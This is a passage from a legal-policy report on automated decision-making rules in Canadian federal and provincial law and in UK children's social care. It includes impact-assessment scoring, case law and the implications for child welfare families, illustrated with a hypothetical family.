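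Under the directive, a department assesses how much risk a system poses, gives it an impact level from I to IV, and follows the duties for that level. The main EU and UK rules depend instead on whether a decision is solely automated.

The directive does not cover most child welfare agencies because they answer to provinces or Indigenous governing bodies. The families they work with may still depend on federal departments for things such as immigration status or disability benefits.

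### Systems that assist an officer

The directive applies if a system makes or supports an administrative decision about a client at any point in the process. An administrative decision is one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision.

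The guide's examples include software that scores a client, recommends a refusal, sorts applications by complexity or summarises a file for an officer. Article 22 might not apply to any of these if an officer was meaningfully involved in the decision. The guide also lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so the directive would cover a risk score that helped a federal department decide whom to investigate.

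Whether the directive applies to a system depends little on the technology used. It can cover both a machine-learning model and a set of rules that officials wrote from experience, because both can replace or assist human judgment. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive protects individuals and businesses, including those outside Canada.

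The directive applies to only about 97 federal institutions and to no private companies. The Canada Revenue Agency's own statute excludes it from the directive, although the agency pays the Canada child benefit, which many families in contact with child welfare agencies rely on. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the armed forces.

Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until it significantly modifies them, for example by using them for a new group of clients. Research and testing are exempt too, but a pilot that affects real clients is covered. National security systems are also exempt, though the guide recommends that departments follow as much of the directive as they safely can. A department can ask a government review board for an exception to a particular requirement.

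### From the questionnaire to the impact level

A department determines a system's impact level by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It publishes the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps the department has taken to manage the risk.

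The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions drafted for the 2025 update. The department must state whether the system will make the decision or support an officer, whether the task requires judgment, how long the effects could last and whether anyone could reverse them. Another question concerns harm to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks. That question is useful for systems that rank cases, because the people they overlook may never receive a decision they could challenge.

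Suppose Maya's family lived in Canada and her mother applied for a federal disability benefit because of her depression. The department uses software that reads medical forms and recommends to an officer whether to approve or refuse the application. The scores below are invented, but the maximums come from the current tool.

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
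| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 31 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **90** | **169** |

The department then adds up its mitigation score, which has a maximum of 77. It earns points for measures such as consulting affected groups, keeping an audit trail and completing a privacy assessment. If it scores at least 80% of the maximum (62 points), it deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

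With 60 mitigation points: 90 ÷ 169 = 53%

With 65 mitigation points: (90 × 0.85) ÷ 169 = 76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

Level I covers scores up to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV 76% and above. The benefit system is therefore at level III with 60 mitigation points and at level II with 65. The same increase in mitigation points would move any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from level III to level II.

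The deduction gives departments a reason to consult people and build in safeguards early. But it can also remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision, even though a wrong refusal would do Maya's mother just as much harm. The deduction also makes level IV hard to reach, since a department with a high mitigation score would need a raw score of about 152 out of 169.

The weighting could also give a simple system that makes very serious decisions a lower level than its consequences seem to justify. The questions about data carry slightly more points than those about the impact on people. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact would get 60 points from those two areas, or 36% of the total, which is only enough for level II. It would need points from other areas to reach a higher level.

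Departments also complete the assessment themselves. If they do not know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions, so a department that knows little about its supplier's software could end up with a lower impact level than one that has investigated it thoroughly.

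### When a human must make the final decision

At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. This rule is in both the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the draft of the 2025 amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft also requires "clearly defined human involvement during the decision-making process". Humans must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them.

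At levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement. Under the draft, humans still take part in quality assurance and can override the system's decisions, but they don't have to review each case.

The draft also replaced the 2023 version's term "human intervention" with "human involvement", which is closer to the ICO's usage.

In the example, an officer would have to decide the mother's application if the system were rated level III. At level II, the directive itself would allow the software to refuse the application without an officer. If the department removed the officer after launch, however, it would have to update the assessment because the system's functions would have changed, and full automation might raise the score.

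The department would also need legal authority for the automated decision, which the directive does not provide. Parliament has sometimes given this authority expressly. The Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, for example, allows automated systems to make decisions under that Act.

A duty to review for accuracy and appropriateness requires more than a signature. But the draft is less specific than the ICO's criteria and does not state how much time officers need or which documents they must see. A department could meet the wording with a rushed review that rarely catches mistakes.

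### The other duties at each level

The table summarises the November 2024 draft. The adopted text numbers some provisions differently, and its details may also differ.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Same as level I | Notice must also direct clients to the published explanation | Same as level III |
| Explanation | General explanation on a website | Also an individual explanation of refusals and regulatory action | Same as level II | Same as level II |
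| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Training | General training for each role | Same as level I | Recurring training that covers technical aspects | Same as level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

Departments must give notice before the decision, through every channel they use to provide the service. In 2023 this duty did not apply at level I. Maya's mother would learn from the application form or website that software would make or help make the decision, even if an officer had the final say.

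If the department refused her application, its **explanation** would have to include the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. She might learn that the software had recommended refusal because a form gave no end date for her treatment, and that the officer had relied on that recommendation. This duty is more useful than the EU rights to an explanation in one respect, because the department must explain a refusal without being asked. But it does not have to give an individual explanation when it approves an application, even if it approves less than the person expected.

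For **peer review**, the department consults outside specialists, such as academics or experts from another public body, and publishes their review or a summary before launching the system. Relevant experience can include testing models for bias or studying the social effects of a policy, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The draft lets a department use a contractor as a reviewer, and at levels II and III the contractor could be the only reviewer. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the department may be reluctant to criticise the system.

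At every level, the department must test the system for accuracy and bias before launch and monitor its results afterwards. The draft would also require the department to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. The records could show whether officers ever disagree with the software, though a count of overrides has the same limits here as at the Austrian employment service.

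The department must also tell people how to challenge the decision. Under the draft, this **recourse** must be timely, effective and easy to access. Neither version creates a new right to human review like those in Article 22 of the EU GDPR and Article 22C of the UK GDPR. Maya's mother would have to use whatever reconsideration or appeal the benefit legislation provided, or apply to a court.

### How published assessments describe the human's role

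Departments publish their assessments on a government website, so outsiders can see how they scored their own systems. In one older assessment, Public Services and Procurement Canada recorded a raw impact score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. The 15% deduction reduced the raw score to 46, and the system was rated level II. The tool's maximum scores were different then, so these scores can't be compared with those in the benefit example.

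A tool for managing employment insurance work helped to prioritise active claims. It scored 30 and was at level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Under the rules at the time, the department could let it make decisions without direct human involvement and did not have to give notice.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2025) describes a tool that matches biometric records and medical assessments to immigration applications. The department says the tool recommends a match and "does not make a decision on behalf of an employee". A wrong match could still delay an application or attach another person's medical results to it, so the applicant depends on the employee to check the recommendation.

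The department describes a newer system, for study permit extensions, in similar terms. In its summary on the Open Government Portal, it presents the system as a way to streamline the eligibility assessment and help decision-makers. That description could fit a system that highlights missing documents or one that approves simple cases by itself. The department's software for sorting visitor visa applications, for example, has automatically approved eligibility in straightforward cases, while officers have made all the refusals.

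Leaving refusals to humans works well for visas, because an applicant is unlikely to object to an automatic approval. This approach would be harder to use in child welfare, where either outcome could harm someone.

### Enforcement inside government

The 2023 version of the directive allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. It also referred to general government rules on consequences for institutions and individual officials. The November 2024 draft deleted this section, but a change to the directive cannot remove the Board's powers under the Act.

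The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees departments' compliance with the directive, advises them on it and maintains the assessment tool. It cannot fine a department or compensate a person for a wrong decision, and nobody outside government enforces the directive as the ICO enforces the UK GDPR. The Treasury Board has the most control over level IV systems, which cannot operate without its approval, but few systems are likely to score that high.

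Publication provides some outside pressure, because journalists, lawyers and advocacy groups can read the assessments and question the answers, but only if the department has completed one. The government has also published an early version of a register of its AI systems. According to the Government of Canada, officials compiled it from sources such as impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. This suggests that the government had no complete list of its systems.

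Mabkhout, using this directive as an example in a *Lex Electronica* article, notes that government directives lack true binding legal status. A person therefore cannot usually have a decision cancelled just because the department breached the directive, but they may have an indirect argument. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that a clear and unqualified official promise about procedure can create a "legitimate expectation", which courts protect as part of the duty to act fairly. If a department's published assessment put a system at level III, an applicant could argue that the department had promised a human decision. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not entitle the applicant to the benefit itself.

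### The Federal Court and assisted decisions

People can ask the Federal Court for judicial review of most federal immigration decisions. The court examines whether the procedure was fair and whether the decision was reasonable. Under *Vavilov* (2019), a decision is reasonable if its reasoning is coherent and justified by the facts and the law. If the decision fails on either ground, the court usually sends the case to a different officer to decide again.

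In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen challenged the refusal of his work permit application. He argued that the process was unfair because the immigration department had used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays information from many applications together and helps officers write their notes. He also questioned the tool's reliability. The department has said that Chinook does not use AI or make decisions.

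The court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. It held that the use of AI was therefore irrelevant to procedural fairness and that the court should judge the decision on its reasonableness in the usual way, and it dismissed the application. Other judges also rejected challenges to Chinook in 2023.

This approach makes sense for a tool that only arranges information, because the officer can still read the application and the court can compare the officer's reasons with the evidence. If an officer used a standard paragraph that ignored an applicant's bank statements, the court could set the refusal aside without deciding whether the software caused the mistake.

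In *Haghshenas*, the officer's responsibility for the decision was central. That reasoning is less convincing if the software evaluates the applicant. If a tool labels an application "high risk", the label might lead the officer to read the documents more sceptically, yet the officer's written reasons might be coherent and never mention it. In *SCHUFA*, the lender's formal responsibility for the final decision did not settle the matter. An applicant in Canada who suspects that a score was decisive would need evidence of how the officer used it, and the department holds most of that evidence.

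The Federal Court was more demanding in *Barre v Canada* (2022). A tribunal had cancelled two women's refugee status after the government submitted evidence comparing their photographs with those of two Kenyan students. The women suspected that officials had matched the photographs using facial recognition software, which they argued was unreliable, particularly for women of colour. The tribunal allowed the government to withhold its method to protect its investigations. The court set aside the cancellation, partly because the tribunal had not properly justified keeping the method secret.

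*Barre* suggests that applicants have a stronger case if they can identify a specific output that the government relied on. Maya's mother would probably achieve little by objecting that her benefit officer used software, but she would have a better chance if she could show that the officer refused her because the software had misread her doctor's form. *Barre* did not depend on the directive, and it does not establish a general right to inspect government software.

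### Federal legislation after Bill C-27

In June 2022, the government introduced Bill C-27, which would have replaced part of Canada's federal data protection law with a new privacy statute for businesses and created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before either house had passed it.

The privacy part would have let people ask a business to explain an automated prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them. It would have covered software that only assists a human, as the directive does, because it included recommendations. But it gave people no right to human review of the decision. The AI part would have put duties on businesses responsible for "high-impact" systems, and the government's proposed amendments included human oversight. As introduced, the AI part did not apply to federal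 government institutions, so departments would still have relied mainly on the directive.

In June 2025 the new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He planned to deal with privacy reform separately.

The bill's failure left two older statutes in place, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000 for businesses and the Privacy Act of 1983 for federal institutions. Neither contained a general restriction on solely automated decisions or a right to human review. The Privacy Act requires federal institutions to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use in a decision is accurate, up to date and complete. Maya's mother could use it to obtain her file and ask for a correction to the doctor's form, but she would still have to rely on the benefit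 legislation or go to court to make the department reconsider its refusal.

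## Canadian provincial law and child welfare agencies

Canada's federal directive does not bind the provincial ministries, mandated societies and Indigenous governing bodies that run child protection. Manitoba, for example, relies on agencies overseen by four authorities, three of them Indigenous. A parent who wants to know whether software affected a decision therefore has to start with provincial privacy law, which in most provinces has no specific rule on automated decisions.

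### Quebec's right to reasons and review

Quebec gives people the clearest rights. Section 65.2 of its access to information act has been in force since 22 September 2023. It applies when a public body uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The body must tell the person this no later than when it informs them of the decision. If the person asks, it must also tell them:

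- what personal information it used;
- the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it;
- that they have a right to have the information corrected.

The body must also let the person submit observations to a member of staff who is able to review the decision.

The Gouvernement du Québec's guide *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels* lists four questions for deciding whether the section applies: whether the public body is making a decision about an individual, whether the decision will affect that person, whether it is based on personal information, and whether it is based exclusively on automated processing. A decision is based exclusively on automated processing if no human intervention has a real effect on it. A supervisor's token approval would therefore not be enough to avoid the rule, as is also the case under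 Article 22 of the EU GDPR.

Unlike Article 22, section 65.2 does not forbid solely automated decisions, so it does not require a Quebec public body to have a contract, explicit consent or a special authorising law before making one. The section also covers more decisions than Article 22, because it does not require a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the guide, the decision only needs to have effects on the person, such as the refusal of a grant or a change in access to health services.

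Quebec's approach is closer to the one the UK has followed since February 2026, but Quebec's safeguards are weaker. A UK controller must explain a significant decision without being asked and must answer a challenge within a fixed time. In Quebec, the person has to ask for the reasons. Section 65.2 sets no deadline for the review and does not expressly require the reviewer to reply, although a court might infer a duty to reply from the general rules on fairness.

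The timing of the notice is also a problem in child protection, because section 65.2 ties it to when the body informs the person of its decision. If software closed a report about a child and nobody told the family, the time for giving notice might never come.

### Which Quebec statute covers a youth protection file

Youth protection in Quebec belongs to the health and social services network, which has its own privacy statute. The access act, *Loi sur l’accès aux documents des organismes publics* (1982), excludes health and social services information held by organisations in that network. *Loi sur les renseignements de santé et de services sociaux* (2023) covers information about the social services a person has received, and several of its sections deal specifically with information obtained under the Youth Protection Act. Section 65 of the 2023 statute, rather than section 65.2 of the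 access act, therefore probably governs automated decisions in a youth protection case.

The family has almost the same rights under either provision. Gouvernement du Québec's *Tableau comparatif entre la Loi sur l’accès aux documents des organismes publics* (2025) shows the two side by side, and they are nearly identical. Under section 65, the reviewer can also be a professional who practises at the organisation but is not on its staff.

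However, the health and social services statute limits who can see a file. A child under 14, such as Maya, can see her own information only through a lawyer in court proceedings. Her parents can normally see it, but the director of youth protection can refuse them access if disclosure would probably harm her health or safety. Section 65 does not mention these limits. A director would have a good argument that the limits still apply, because a parent could otherwise use a request for reasons to obtain information that the director had lawfully withheld.

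The Youth Protection Act limits automation more strictly than either privacy statute. Section 32 reserves certain decisions for the director and authorised staff, including whether to accept a report and whether a child is in danger. An agency that left these decisions to software would probably be acting without legal authority, even if it gave the family notice and reasons. Section 65 is likely to matter more for decisions that no statute reserves for a person, such as a family's place on a waiting list.

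Quebec also regulates some profiling when a human makes the decision. An organisation that collects information from a person using technology that can profile them must first tell them about the technology and explain how to activate the profiling function. This rule could cover an online questionnaire that rates a parent's answers. It is less clear whether it covers a risk score calculated later from records the agency already holds.

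### Ontario's unfinished rules on AI

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* names children's aid societies among the public sector bodies it can cover, but its main duties on AI do not yet bind them. Section 6 would require a body to disclose its use of AI and ensure that an individual "exercises oversight of the use" of the system. Section 5 would require public information, an accountability framework and steps to manage risk. Both sections apply only to the bodies and circumstances that the government specifies in regulations.

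The Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 into force on 29 January 2025. Two sets of regulations followed on 1 July 2026, but neither is about AI.

| Part of the scheme | Status | Effect on children's aid societies |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 5 and 6, on AI | In force, but dependent on regulations | No duties until regulations name them |
| Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026), on cyber security | In force | Must assess their security and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
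| Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), on digital information about under-18s | In force | None, because it covers only school boards |
| Regulations on AI | Apparently none | None |

The law firm Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) noted in March that the government had issued no regulation on AI. In September, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still said the expected benefits depended on whether regulations are approved.

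Even if the government names the societies in a regulation, a human may not have to review each decision. As with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a system's use can be overseen in other ways, and the regulation would have to specify which are sufficient. The provincial Act's definition of AI is similar to the EU's, so it would probably not cover a form scored by adding up fixed points.

The Act gives families little help if a society breaks the rules. Under section 13, failure to comply does not invalidate a decision, so a parent could not have an investigation set aside merely because nobody had overseen the software. Under section 12, the Act creates no private duty of care, which makes it harder to sue for compensation. According to *Ontario’s new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force* (Cardy, 2025), the final version did not address the concerns Ontario's privacy commissioner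 raised in extensive comments on the bill.

Ontario also has a Responsible Use of AI Directive, but it binds only ministries and provincial agencies. The Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* web page suggests that other organisations use the directive's principles when writing their own policies.

For now, families have to rely on Ontario's child protection statute, the Child, Youth and Family Services Act, 2017. Part X gives people rights to see and correct their personal information. A parent can also complain to the Child and Family Services Review Board that a children's aid society failed to give reasons for a decision affecting the parent's interests, and the board can order written reasons. The parent can complain whether or not software was involved, but has to know that the decision was made.

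### Alberta and the other provinces

Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act took effect on 11 June 2025. When a public body collects personal information directly from someone, it must tell them if it intends to put the information into an automated system that generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions. Unlike Quebec's rule, this requirement covers software that only assists a human. A protection worker who planned to have software draft a report from an interview would probably have to tell the parent first.

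The Alberta act does not give the parent a right to an explanation of the software's output or to a human review. Its notice requirement applies only to information that the person provides directly, so if an agency built a score entirely from a teacher's report and old police records, the parent might not receive a notice.

No other province appears to have an equivalent to Quebec's rights to notice, reasons and review. In British Columbia, Saskatchewan, Manitoba and the Atlantic provinces, people have to rely on general rights to see and correct their information, and on the rules of fair procedure.

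| Province | Rule on automated decisions | What a family can obtain under it |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Covers solely automated decisions | Notice, reasons on request and a chance to address a reviewer |
| Ontario | AI duties await regulations | Nothing yet |
| Alberta | Covers planned use of an automated system, including as an aid | Notice when the body collects information from them |
| Other provinces | Apparently no specific rule | Only general privacy rights |

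### Fair procedure when software assists

Canadian courts require public bodies to follow a fair procedure when they make decisions that affect a person's rights or interests. This duty applies regardless of how much of the decision is automated. It also covers Ontario's children's aid societies when they use their statutory powers, even though they are private corporations.

In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada said that what fairness requires depends on the nature of the decision, the statute, the importance of the decision to the person affected, any legitimate expectations and the body's own choice of procedure. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen with four Canadian-born children, had asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. The Court held that a decision this important required written reasons.

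Parents are entitled to particularly strong procedural protection when the state seeks to separate them from their children. In *G(J)* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a mother in New Brunswick needed a state-funded lawyer for a fair hearing when the government sought to keep her three children in care longer. Parents can expect much less protection at the start of an investigation, because the agency has not yet reached a conclusion and an early warning could endanger the child. At that stage, fairness may require little more than that the agency keep an open mind and give the parent a chance to respond before it makes an important finding.

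Under *Vavilov*, the 2019 Supreme Court judgment on reasonableness, the reasons for a decision must also reflect how serious its consequences are. Suppose an agency refuses to return a child because the family's risk score is "high". If the score counts a violent partner who has since moved away, and the mother has proved this, the agency's reasons should address her evidence, not just repeat the score.

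*Baker* also involved two officials, one who prepared notes and one who signed the refusal. The notes contained hostile remarks about Baker's mental health and the number of her children. The Court treated the notes as the reasons for the decision and found that they created a reasonable apprehension of bias, which the second official's signature did not remove. A parent could make a similar argument about a biased summary drafted by software, although a court would have to decide how far a rule about an official's attitude applies to software.

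Another principle is that the person who hears a case must decide it. In *Consolidated-Bathurst* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed members of Ontario's labour board to discuss a draft decision with colleagues who had not heard the evidence. The members had to remain free to reach their own conclusion, and the discussion could not reopen the facts. In *Tremblay* (1992), the Court objected to a Quebec tribunal's system that could force members to submit a draft decision to their colleagues, because it put too much pressure on the people responsible for the case.

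By analogy, a supervisor could consult a risk score but should not have to follow it. An agency that required three levels of approval whenever staff departed from the score might put the same kind of pressure on them as the Quebec tribunal put on its members. The analogy is weaker for screening referrals than for formal hearings, because screening is preliminary work, which an agency can usually divide among several employees. As in the federal immigration cases, a family would also need evidence of how the supervisor used the score.

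### The tools Canadian agencies use

The best-documented risk tools in Canadian child protection are structured forms. Ontario, British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Manitoba have used versions of Structured Decision Making, a set of tools developed in the United States. The set includes an actuarial risk assessment, which assigns points for facts that were associated with later maltreatment in past cases.

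Ontario's 2016 manual for child protection workers includes a risk assessment form. The worker answers questions about matters such as earlier investigations, the number of children and the caregivers' problems. Separate scales for neglect and abuse each produce a risk level, and the higher level becomes the overall result. The worker can depart from this result with a supervisor's approval.

Other forms in the set are not actuarial. Workers use a safety assessment, for example, to judge whether the child is in immediate danger and what could protect the child now. They need to judge this separately from long-term risk, because a child can be in immediate danger even if the family's long-term risk score is low.

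An actuarial form changes little when the worker completes it on a screen and a computer adds up the points. The worker still has to judge, for example, whether a father's drinking is a problem, which goes beyond the data entry that the ICO does not count as human involvement. But if the agency let the total determine the outcome automatically, Quebec's rule could apply, because it covers simple calculations as well as machine learning.

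There appears to be no public record of a Canadian child welfare agency using a machine-learning score to accept or close reports. Canada also seems to have no national survey of transcription and drafting tools like the one for English local authorities. Agencies may still use such software without any public record of it, since the provinces do not generally require them to publish a list of their tools.

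In November 2026 the Ontario government introduced a bill that would require standardised human trafficking risk assessments in child welfare (So, 2026, *New Ontario law to bolster child and family services*). So's list of the bill's measures does not specify whether workers would use a form or predictive software. The bill followed a review that found that non-Indigenous children's aid societies needed better oversight and accountability.

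### Ewert and tools that nobody has validated

Even a form that a social worker fills in by hand can be unfair if its developers never checked whether it works for the people it is used to assess. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a case about federal prisons.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that prison officials used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous people, because researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people.

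The federal corrections statute required the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners was accurate. The majority held that this duty covered the results of the tools as well as basic facts such as a prisoner's age. The prison service had known about the concerns since 2000 but had kept using the tools without adequate research. It had therefore broken the law, even though Ewert had not proved that the tools overestimated his risk. Two judges disagreed on this point because they thought the duty concerned accurate record-keeping, not the scientific validity of a test.

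The Court declared that the prison service had breached its duty, but it did not ban the tools. The service could do the research and then keep, change or abandon the tools depending on the results. Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms failed, partly because he had not shown that the tools worked less well for Indigenous prisoners.

*Ewert* does not automatically apply to child welfare, because it interpreted a prison statute. Families would need to find a similar duty in provincial law. Quebec's health and social services statute requires organisations to keep information up to date, accurate and complete for the purposes for which they use it. A parent could argue that a risk score is not accurate for that purpose if nobody has tested it on families like theirs. The agency could reply, like the dissenting judges in *Ewert*, that it had recorded the score correctly.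 It could add that Quebec's duty is worded differently and that the corrections statute specifically required the prison service to respond to the needs of Indigenous people.

The parent's argument seems stronger if the agency has known about the problem for years. *Ewert* would then support a demand for proper testing, but not necessarily a demand for a new decision about the family.

### Indigenous children and the 2019 federal act

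The validity of risk tools matters especially for Indigenous families. In the 2021 census, Indigenous children were 7.7% of children under 15 but 53.8% of those in foster care in private homes. These figures allow a comparison of the two groups' rates:

(53.8 ÷ 7.7) ÷ (46.2 ÷ 92.3) ≈ 14

In the census figures, an Indigenous child was about 14 times as likely as a non-Indigenous child to be in foster care. These figures exclude children in group homes, and they do not show how much of the difference is due to risk tools. Poverty, poor housing, underfunded services and the effects of residential schools, which separated generations of Indigenous children from their families, also contribute.

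A risk tool can reproduce these differences. Developers often test a tool against later reports or confirmed investigations, because they cannot observe all the harm that occurs. Suppose that in each of two communities, 100 of every 1,000 families harm a child. Professionals detect 80 of these cases in the community they watch more closely and 50 in the other. A tool based on those records would rate the first community as riskier even though the true rates are the same. Its predictions could still look accurate if the difference in surveillance continued.

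Points for earlier investigations can have a similar effect, since a family that was scrutinized more in the past gets a higher score now. But removing the tool would not necessarily make decisions fairer, because social workers who rely on their own judgment may make the same assumptions and be less consistent. An agency would need to compare decisions made with and without the tool, and ask Indigenous communities what the score leaves out.

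The federal Act respecting First Nations, Inuit and Métis children, youth and families came into force on 1 January 2020. Unlike the directive on automated decisions, it sets minimum standards that apply to provincial agencies. It does not mention software, but section 15 prohibits removing an Indigenous child solely because of the family's socio-economic conditions, including poverty and inadequate housing. A "high" risk score based only on overcrowding and low income therefore could not justify removal.

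The Act also makes cultural continuity and substantive equality guiding principles, and requires agencies to prioritize preventive services where this is consistent with the child's best interests. Before taking a significant measure, an agency must normally notify the parents and the relevant Indigenous governing body. That body could then challenge the agency's reliance on an untested tool, though the Act does not expressly entitle it to an explanation of how the tool works.

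Indigenous groups can also replace provincial rules with their own laws under the Act, which the Supreme Court upheld unanimously in February 2024. Cowessess First Nation in Saskatchewan brought its own child welfare law into force in 2021. Once an Indigenous governing body has reached a coordination agreement with the federal and provincial governments, or has made reasonable efforts to do so for a year, its law generally prevails over conflicting provincial child welfare law. The governing body could therefore forbid agencies from scoring its families with a tool that nobody has validated for those families.

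## Children's social care in the UK

The *Children Act 1989*, the main child protection statute in England and Wales, gives some decisions to local authorities and others to the courts. It does not mention software, but its wording affects how much of this decision-making an authority can automate. Data protection law adds restrictions because almost every child's file contains information about someone's health or ethnicity.

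### Who has to decide

Under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, a local authority has a general duty to provide services for children in need in its area. In *R (G) v Barnet* (2003), the House of Lords held by a majority that this duty does not entitle an individual child to a particular service. Even if an assessment finds that a child needs help, the authority has considerable freedom to decide what to offer.

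Section 47, in *Part V Protection of Children* of the Act, is more demanding. An authority with reasonable cause to suspect significant harm to a child must make the enquiries it considers necessary to decide whether to act. It must take reasonable steps to see the child, unless it already has enough information about her, and must consider her wishes and feelings as far as practicable. If her parents refuse to let anyone see her, the authority must apply for a court order unless it is satisfied it can protect her without one. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* adds that a social worker should lead the enquiries.

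Only a court can make a care order, which places a child in the authority's care. Under section 31, the court must be satisfied that the child is suffering, or likely to suffer, significant harm, either because their care falls below a reasonable standard or because they are beyond their parents' control. A senior manager at the authority decides whether to apply, on a solicitor's advice, according to *Applications supervision and care orders* by Cafcass, which advises the family courts in England on children's interests. A risk score can influence a case even if the judge never sees it, because it may have led the authority to collect evidence about the family.

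Wales replaced section 17 with its own Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014 but still uses sections 31 and 47. Northern Ireland has similar provisions in the Children (Northern Ireland) Order 1995. In Scotland, an independent official called the children's reporter decides whether a child may need compulsory measures, and a panel called a children's hearing decides whether to impose them. If the family disputes the facts, a judge called a sheriff decides whether they are true.

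### Whether opening or closing a case is significant

The UK rules on automated decisions apply only to significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Opening a section 47 enquiry is almost certainly a significant decision, because officials will try to see the child, health bodies and other authorities must normally help by providing information, and parents who refuse access may have to go to court. These consequences begin before the enquiry reaches any conclusion, which weakens any argument by an authority that it is only gathering facts.

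It would be harder to show that closing Maya's referral has a legal effect, because section 17 does not entitle her to a particular service. The better argument is that closure has a similarly significant effect, because she may remain in danger or go without help. The authority could reply that many families whose referrals it closes did not need anything, but it cannot know which families those are until somebody has considered the referral. It would be sensible to treat closure as significant whenever a referral suggests harm or neglect, but not when someone has only asked for the address of a playgroup.

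Under the statutory guidance in England, a qualified supervisor or manager should decide what happens to a referral. An authority that let software close referrals on its own would therefore need a good reason to depart from the guidance, even if data protection law allowed this use of software.

### Data on health and ethnicity

If an authority let software close low-scoring referrals, and the score used Maya's mother's depression, the authority would need either explicit consent or both a law permitting this and a substantial public interest. It could not rely on a contract because it has none with the family.

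A score that leaves out health data and uses only school attendance, housing and police records might avoid the restriction, because police records about criminal offences have their own rules but are not special category data. However, a housing record may reveal that someone is disabled, and a score without any health information would omit much of what a social worker needs to know.

**Consent** is as poor a basis here as under the EU GDPR, because a parent may not feel free to refuse. Maya is too young to consent, and her mother, whom the authority may suspect, could withdraw her own consent at any time. Her mother also could not consent for a former partner whose records contributed to the score.

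Agreeing to receive help is also different from consenting to an automated decision. Under *Working together*, families can decline an assessment for Family Help, the voluntary support that authorities and their partners offer. Practitioners should still tell families that their data will be recorded and shared, which shows that the authority does not rely on consent for its ordinary records.

The authority might argue that a general statutory duty is enough for a decision to be required or authorised by law under Article 22B, which does not say that the law must mention automation. Section 47 requires the authority to decide whether to act. The ICO also accepted, in guidance written before the 2026 reform, that an organisation might be able to rely on a general statutory power if automation was reasonable in the circumstances. The authority could add that the authorising law no longer needs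 to contain safeguards, because Article 22C now supplies them.

The difficulty with this argument is that nearly everything a public authority does rests on some statutory power. If any power were enough, this part of Article 22B would hardly restrict public authorities at all. Section 47 also depends on what the authority suspects and considers necessary, and requires it to take account of the child's wishes, so it is a weak basis for leaving that judgment to software. The authority would have a better case for automating decisions about a routine service under section 17, such as a subsidised place at a holiday club, where it could set clear criteria in advance. No court appears to have decided the point.

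Even with a suitable law, the authority would have to meet one of the substantial public interest conditions in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. The table shows three that might seem relevant.

| Condition | What it covers | Use for a decision about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory functions | Using data where necessary for a function that legislation gives the authority | Possible |
| Safeguarding children | Protecting a child from neglect or harm without consent, for example because asking for consent would undermine the protection | The closest fit |
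| Equality monitoring | Comparing how an organisation treats different groups | None, because it excludes decisions about particular people |

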